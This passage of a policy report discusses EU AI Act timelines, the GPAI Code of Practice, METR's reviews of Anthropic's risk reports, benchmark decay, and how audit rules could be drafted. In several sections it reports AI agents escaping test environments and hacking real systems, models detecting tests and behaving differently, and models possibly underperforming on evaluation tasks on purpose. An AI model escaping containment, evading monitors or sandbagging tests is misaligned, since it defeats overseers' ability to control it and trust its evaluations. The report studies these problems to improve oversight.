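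The EU then postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. According to the amending regulation, the EU did this because the standards were late and national authorities were set up late.

Sources differ on when the EU adopted this regulation. Parliament's research service gives 29 May 2026, which can't be right because the regulation cites Parliament's position of 16 June and the Council's decision of 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release from the day of the vote, records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later.

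A high-risk system launched before the new dates falls under these rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and users must comply by August 2030. If the CV company starts selling its program in November 2027, it may never have to assess that version. The rule spares companies from redoing old products, but it also gives them a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements that would count as significant. AI products change so often that many will probably lose the exemption within a few years.

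### A code instead of a standard for general-purpose models

The models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude don't go through this procedure. Since August 2025, their developers have had separate duties to document their models and respect copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as a model helping someone make weapons. No harmonised standard covers these duties, and by October 2026 the Commission hadn't asked for one.

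Developers can instead use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signatories by August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it meets its duties. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties but must explain and defend its own way of meeting them. Signing therefore saves work and reduces uncertainty, but it doesn't shift the burden of proof as a harmonised standard would. Under EU law, only harmonised standards that the Commission has cited give a presumption of conformity, and lawmakers confirmed in the 2026 regulation that the Code does not. They used the Code's limited legal effect to justify a lighter procedure, in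 which the Commission publishes its assessment of whether the Code is adequate and no longer needs a formal legal act to approve it.

The Code has its own process requirements. Commitment 8 requires developers to decide who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risks, to give those people enough resources, and to promote a healthy risk culture. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines this commitment, finds that the allocation of responsibilities most needs clarifying, and offers a detailed checklist.

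Clearer duties would help, since many developers' safety frameworks are weak on internal audit. But a checklist also makes it easier to comply by drawing up an organisation chart, and it is much harder to check from documents whether the person named as responsible can stop a release.

### What the Commission can now do

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports. The Commission can now demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For many products that a developer builds on its own model, the Commission's AI Office can also inspect company premises in the EU, order access to the system and bring in independent auditors.

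These powers let the Commission look beyond a company's documents, which the researchers who scored developers' public promises couldn't do. It is still unclear how much the Commission will use them. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

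The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, which could limit an investigation. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the exemption covers these incidents. If they are right, a developer could follow the Code for its released models while its most dangerous experiments remained largely outside the law.

### Who writes the standards

A standard that shifts the burden of proof has some of the force of law, but private organisations write it. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominated work on AI standards. It wanted the experts' employers, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings to be made public.

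The group had already asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, and the Commission answered that it had no documents showing them. W3C, by contrast, names the employers of the people who work on its accessibility guidelines.

The Commission defended its oversight. In James Elliott Construction (2016), the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and required the Commission to monitor their development closely. Seven Commission officials observe the committee that drafts the AI standards and advise it on the law, but they don't vote or write the text. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that doesn't match the law, but it doesn't consider itself entitled to interfere with technical content that complies.

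The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, largely accepted this defence. Her decision of 25 November 2026 found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them (summarised in European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). But she asked the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open, and publicised this request two days later (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her suggestions don't bind the Commission, which can only encourage the standards bodies to follow them.

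### Does product law suit AI?

The EU has used this division of labour since 1985. Legislators set essential requirements, such as product safety, and standards bodies work out the technical detail. The approach has advantages for AI. A company can use a better method than the one in the standard. The servers with newer encryption, by contrast, failed national guidelines because the guidelines didn't list that encryption. Self-assessment is also cheaper than sending an outside assessor to every maker of hiring software, and Europe is still setting up its system for approving such assessors.

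Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mostly delayed the problem without fixing it. Corporate Europe Observatory objects instead that companies have too much influence over what the requirements will mean in practice. Both can be right, since small firms may struggle with paperwork that large firms helped to design.

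The analogy with ordinary products is weakest where a requirement involves a value judgement. Engineers can agree on how much weight a lift cable must hold and test the cable in a laboratory, but they have no special right to decide how large a difference between men and women a hiring program may show in its results. If the standard leaves the figure out, each provider will choose its own, at least until an authority or a court objects.

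Product law also relies on authorities that check goods after they go on sale. These checks matter most for self-assessed systems, because an authority may be the first outsider to see the company's evidence. In New York, however, the city department that enforces the hiring software law missed most of the possible violations that state auditors found at the same companies. European authorities will have stronger powers, but if setting them up takes several months longer, they will have little time before December 2027 to hire people who can test a CV-ranking program.

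## What follows for the design of AI safety standards and audits?

People who write AI safety standards can learn from websites, factories and web servers, but frontier models differ from all three in ways that affect auditing.

Auditing frontier AI is easier in one respect, because so few companies build frontier models that an auditor can examine each company closely. British accessibility monitors could examine only a small share of their websites in detail, whereas METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a single pilot that assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But small numbers also make it hard to learn which audit rules work. Researchers in Gujarat could randomly assign hundreds of factories to old or new rules, but half a dozen AI developers are too few for such an experiment.

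The gravest harms are also rare, which makes them hard to measure. Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 independent tasks and sees no dangerous response. If the true rate of dangerous responses is *p*, the chance of this clean result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% only when *p* is above about 0.3%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the test can't rule out a rate of nearly three in a thousand. At that rate, a million similar tasks a day would produce almost 3,000 dangerous responses.

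The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes models that suspect they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Volkswagen similarly programmed diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and pollute less during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and the fraud was discovered after researchers measured emissions in normal driving. An AI model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, but auditors can check for this in the same way, by examining records of ordinary use.

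### What METR found at Anthropic

Reviews by METR, a non-profit evaluator, let readers compare one company's judgement of its own risk with an outsider's. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes its case in numbered claims, such as that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. METR reviewed two sections of the report.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That reason will no longer hold as models become more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".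 Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had much more access for its work on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

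METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the more reassuring public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher but could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. Anthropic gave METR the fuller version, so it didn't conceal the information as Gujarat's auditors did. Still, the public learned only that the company put its speedup below two, not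 how close it was. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

The public can't check METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable ground for secrecy, since faster competitors would add to the risk under study. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to obtain the full report. A government reader with access could at least say whether the redacted evidence supports the published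 conclusion.

METR agreed in both cases that the risk was low, so Anthropic's self-assessment wasn't badly wrong. But the company was overconfident about the strength of its evidence and its distance from its own threshold. It had also been overconfident in the earlier February edition. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers that edition, concludes that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim of very low risk.

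Preparing for an outside review also led Anthropic to find an incident it had missed. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. While assembling material for METR in August, it found transcripts that the search had missed, and they contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A commentary on the risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), also points out that a gap in the company's classifiers (programs that screen for misuse) went unnoticed for eleven months.

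### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Such ties might disqualify a financial auditor.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models for the work, and it has published conclusions unfavorable to the company. Its ties to Anthropic make those conclusions more credible, because a friendly reviewer has little reason to invent criticism. The ties are a greater concern when METR relies on evidence nobody else can see to agree that risk is low.

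Access has since become more regular. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces employee-like access for METR and says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require some redactions. It also cites Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face, who says expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Evaluators with full access could still miss a fault if they had no good test for it.

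### Fixed tests wear out

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard measure of how well AI models write software. It consists of 500 real bugs from public software projects. A model receives a description of a bug and changes the code, and automated tests then check whether the change works.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Prior exposure raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so nobody can correct a score without knowing the size of both effects. A score of 70% meant something different once models had trained on the answers, even though the 500 problems hadn't changed.

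METR has a similar problem with HCAST, a set of tasks it uses to measure how long a task AI can complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34% of the tasks have public solutions. It isn't clear how many of those METR used in its best-known measurements.

If a regulator wrote either test into law, replacing it would be hard because companies would have built their procedures around it. A better law would state the purpose and let the tests expire unless an expert body renews them. That body should also keep some tests private and replace them regularly. Browsers already do something similar with GREASE, sending varying values to expose servers that can handle only familiar ones. Outsiders can't find faults in private tests, so a second expert group should audit them. OpenAI found the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified by auditing them.

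### Who picks the auditor, and who checks the result

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that a frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The word "engage" suggests that the developer would choose the evaluator. Factories in Gujarat also chose their own auditors, and false reports fell sharply when researchers assigned and paid the auditors centrally and rechecked their readings.

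The payment reform would transfer easily to AI audits. Developers could pay a levy into a fund that a public body would use to hire evaluators. Random assignment would help less, because so few organisations can evaluate a frontier model that each would soon be assigned to the same developer again. An evaluator might then be lenient to stay on good terms with the developer. Governments could reduce this problem by training more evaluators or employing some themselves.

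Rechecks would also be harder than in Gujarat, where two engineers who measured the same chimney should have got similar numbers. METR's central estimate, based on one index of Anthropic's models, was that progress had become 1.9 times as fast. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. A developer who could choose the analysis after seeing the data could probably find a figure below any threshold in that range. So a standard should fix the method before the data are collected and require the developer to publish the range as well as the central figure.

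### When to look again, and what to publish

A single check just before release misses what happens earlier. Developers use new models internally for weeks or months before release, and the incidents Anthropic disclosed happened during testing. In a June progress report, METR (2026) prefers periodic assessments of the whole company to a single check at release.

Scheduled reviews aren't enough, because a model can change a great deal between them. Events such as a serious incident, a weakened safeguard or a large gain in capability should also trigger a new assessment. The gain should be measured from the last version assessed. Suppose a five-point rise on a test triggers a review, but each update is compared only with the one before. A developer could then release three updates of four points each, raising the score by 12 points, without triggering a review.

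Terms of publication matter as much as access. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review and didn't use it. But readers would probably never have heard of a vetoed review, so the reviews published under such terms may be the more favorable ones. New York's hiring law has the same flaw, since employers with bad results may be the ones that publish nothing. A public register that lists each review when it starts would show which ones were never published. Redaction statements like METR's should also be a standard requirement, because they let readers see what kind of evidence is missing.

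### Who could turn a developer away

Browser makers enforced the rules for certificate issuers by refusing to trust those that broke them. No company has quite that position in AI. Cloud providers come closest, since a developer can't train or run a frontier model without huge numbers of chips. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also build models and have invested in other developers, so they would lose money if they refused service to a partner and would face accusations of sabotage if they refused it to a rival.

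Large buyers have fewer conflicts of interest. A government could refuse to buy models from developers that hadn't passed an outside assessment, and few developers would want to lose that market. The US government's experience with buying accessible software suggests that agencies would also need staff to check what suppliers told them.

Insurers have a reason to check, but mostly to prevent ordinary losses. Suppose a policy pays at most $50 million, and each year there is a 1% chance of an accident costing $40 million and a 0.1% chance of a disaster costing $10 billion. The insurer expects to pay $400,000 a year for accidents and $50,000 for disasters. Disasters make up 11% of its expected costs but 96% of society's, because society's expected loss from disasters is $10 million a year. The insurer would sensibly spend most of its effort on preventing accidents.

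### One rule drafted three ways

Nearly every proposal for AI safety includes testing for dangerous capabilities before release. As advice, it might read:

> Developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities before release.

A developer can follow this with one afternoon of easy questions, or skip it and tell nobody why. A checklist item leaves a record:

> Has the developer tested the model for dangerous capabilities before release? Attach the results.

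This is better, because an assessor can find a missing report. But the developer can test an earlier version, make little effort to bring out what the model can do, and attach the results. It can even find that the model is dangerous, tick "yes" and release it. A requirement with an independent repeat might read:

> Before anyone outside the training team uses a model, the developer MUST run the 100 tasks in Annex A with safeguards off and with at least the tools customers will have. An assessor appointed by the regulator MUST repeat 20 of those tasks, chosen at random, on the same version and add tasks the developer has not seen. If the two success rates differ by more than chance would explain, the higher one counts. A developer MUST NOT release a model with a success rate above 20% until the assessor confirms that the safeguards in Annex B work.

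Suppose the developer reports 12 successes in 100, and the assessor gets six in 20, or 30%. If the model had a 12% chance on each task, it would get six or more successes by luck about once in 40 repeats, so the 30% counts and the model can't go on sale yet. This doesn't mean the developer cheated, since the assessor may have written better instructions for the model. Under the checklist, the file would have shown 12% and the model would have gone on sale.

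A determined developer could still meet this version loosely, in ways that resemble disputes that have already happened:

- It could count the whole company as the training team. OpenAI's outside testers finished only after broad internal use.
- It could argue that the annex doesn't apply to this type of product, as xAI did when it exempted a coding model from its limit on lying.
- It could release the model and then improve it in small steps, which this draft doesn't cover at all.
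- It could train the model to do badly on tasks like those in the annex. The unseen tasks would catch this only if the model didn't hold back on them too.

The drafter can close the first three gaps by defining the team, letting the regulator decide which products the rule covers, and adding a cumulative trigger for updates. The fourth needs better science, along with monitoring after release, because wording can't close it.

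### What people are proposing

| Proposal | Who examines the developer | What the developer loses by failing |
|---|---|---|
| AVERI's frontier AI auditing | Outside auditors with access to confidential information | Nothing, unless a law, buyer or insurer demands the audit |
| Safety cases | Whoever reviews the developer's written argument | Depends on the reviewer's powers |
| AIUC-1 | An outside auditor who also runs technical tests | A certificate that can help with insurance |
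| State-licensed verifiers | Private bodies that a state approves | Some legal protection |
| Amodei's plan | Embedded evaluators, outside testers and the government | The right to continue risky training |

AVERI, a research institute founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposes four levels of assurance. They range from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checking that would remain reliable even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. Readers could use the levels to judge how much an audit could have detected, which they can't do with an ordinary certificate. METR's October review, which was based on one document, would rank well below the work it did during eleven weeks on site.

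A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It suits AI because the developer has to explain why a test result matters, and a reviewer can challenge each step, as METR did with Anthropic's claims. But a safety case can also be a mere formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed serious hazards. Paying an independent opponent to argue that the system is unsafe would help.

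The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's AIUC-1 standard for AI agents links certification to insurance. An insurer that pays when a certified agent fails has a reason to keep the standard rigorous, whereas TRUSTe had no such stake in the seals it issued. Because insurers limit what they pay, this approach is better suited to failures like a customer-service agent inventing refunds than to catastrophes.

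A 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed that the state approve private verifiers and give some legal protection to developers they certified. Competing verifiers might find better methods than a regulator would. But if developers can choose their verifier, verifiers might also compete to be lenient, so the state would have to recheck their work and withdraw approval where necessary.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, offers the broadest plan. It proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. In an earlier essay, Amodei compared this kind of regulation to aviation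 regulation, where an agency can ground an unsafe aircraft.

Critics had attacked his ideas before the November plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, supported regulation but didn't want AI companies to design it. The November plan partly answers them by giving the government power to stop a developer, but its effect depends heavily on how hard that power is to use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden much state law. Nathan Calvin said the draft set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a system, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better. If the government could never meet the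 conditions for using its power, the law itself would permit loose conformance.

The plan's prospects are uncertain. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and may pass a bill. The White House may oppose it, however.

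### Three objections to stricter rules

Precise rules go out of date faster than vague ones, but vague rules last longer only because they require little. Under American encryption guidance from 2019, some of the safest connections now count as failures. An expiry date on each technical annex would force someone to review it. Developers could also use a different method if an assessor agreed that it was at least as good. The assessor has to make that decision because developers have tended to settle doubtful cases in their own favour.

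Precise rules can reward box-ticking, especially if developers know every test in advance. But vague promises haven't prevented it either. Companies met the White House commitment on protecting children by pointing to partnerships and research. Meeting precise criteria can also help people, as when users with visual impairments did better on websites that met more of the accessibility criteria. Unseen and repeated tests make it harder for developers to pass without doing the work.

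The objection about incumbents is partly right. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff, and a federal law that cancelled stricter state laws would suit them. The cost of the audits is a weaker argument. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about half a year of one person's work. Even if Anthropic put ten times as much work into preparing, the expense would be small for any company that can afford to train a frontier model. A small firm that builds a product on someone else's model couldn't afford it as easily, so the heaviest duties should fall only on developers of the most capable models.

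A waiting period for "much stronger" models could hurt or help the leading developer, depending on how the law defines the term. If the baseline is the best model in the world, only the leader has to wait, and rivals can catch up. If the baseline is the developer's own previous model, a newcomer making rapid progress also has to wait, and the leader keeps its advantage.
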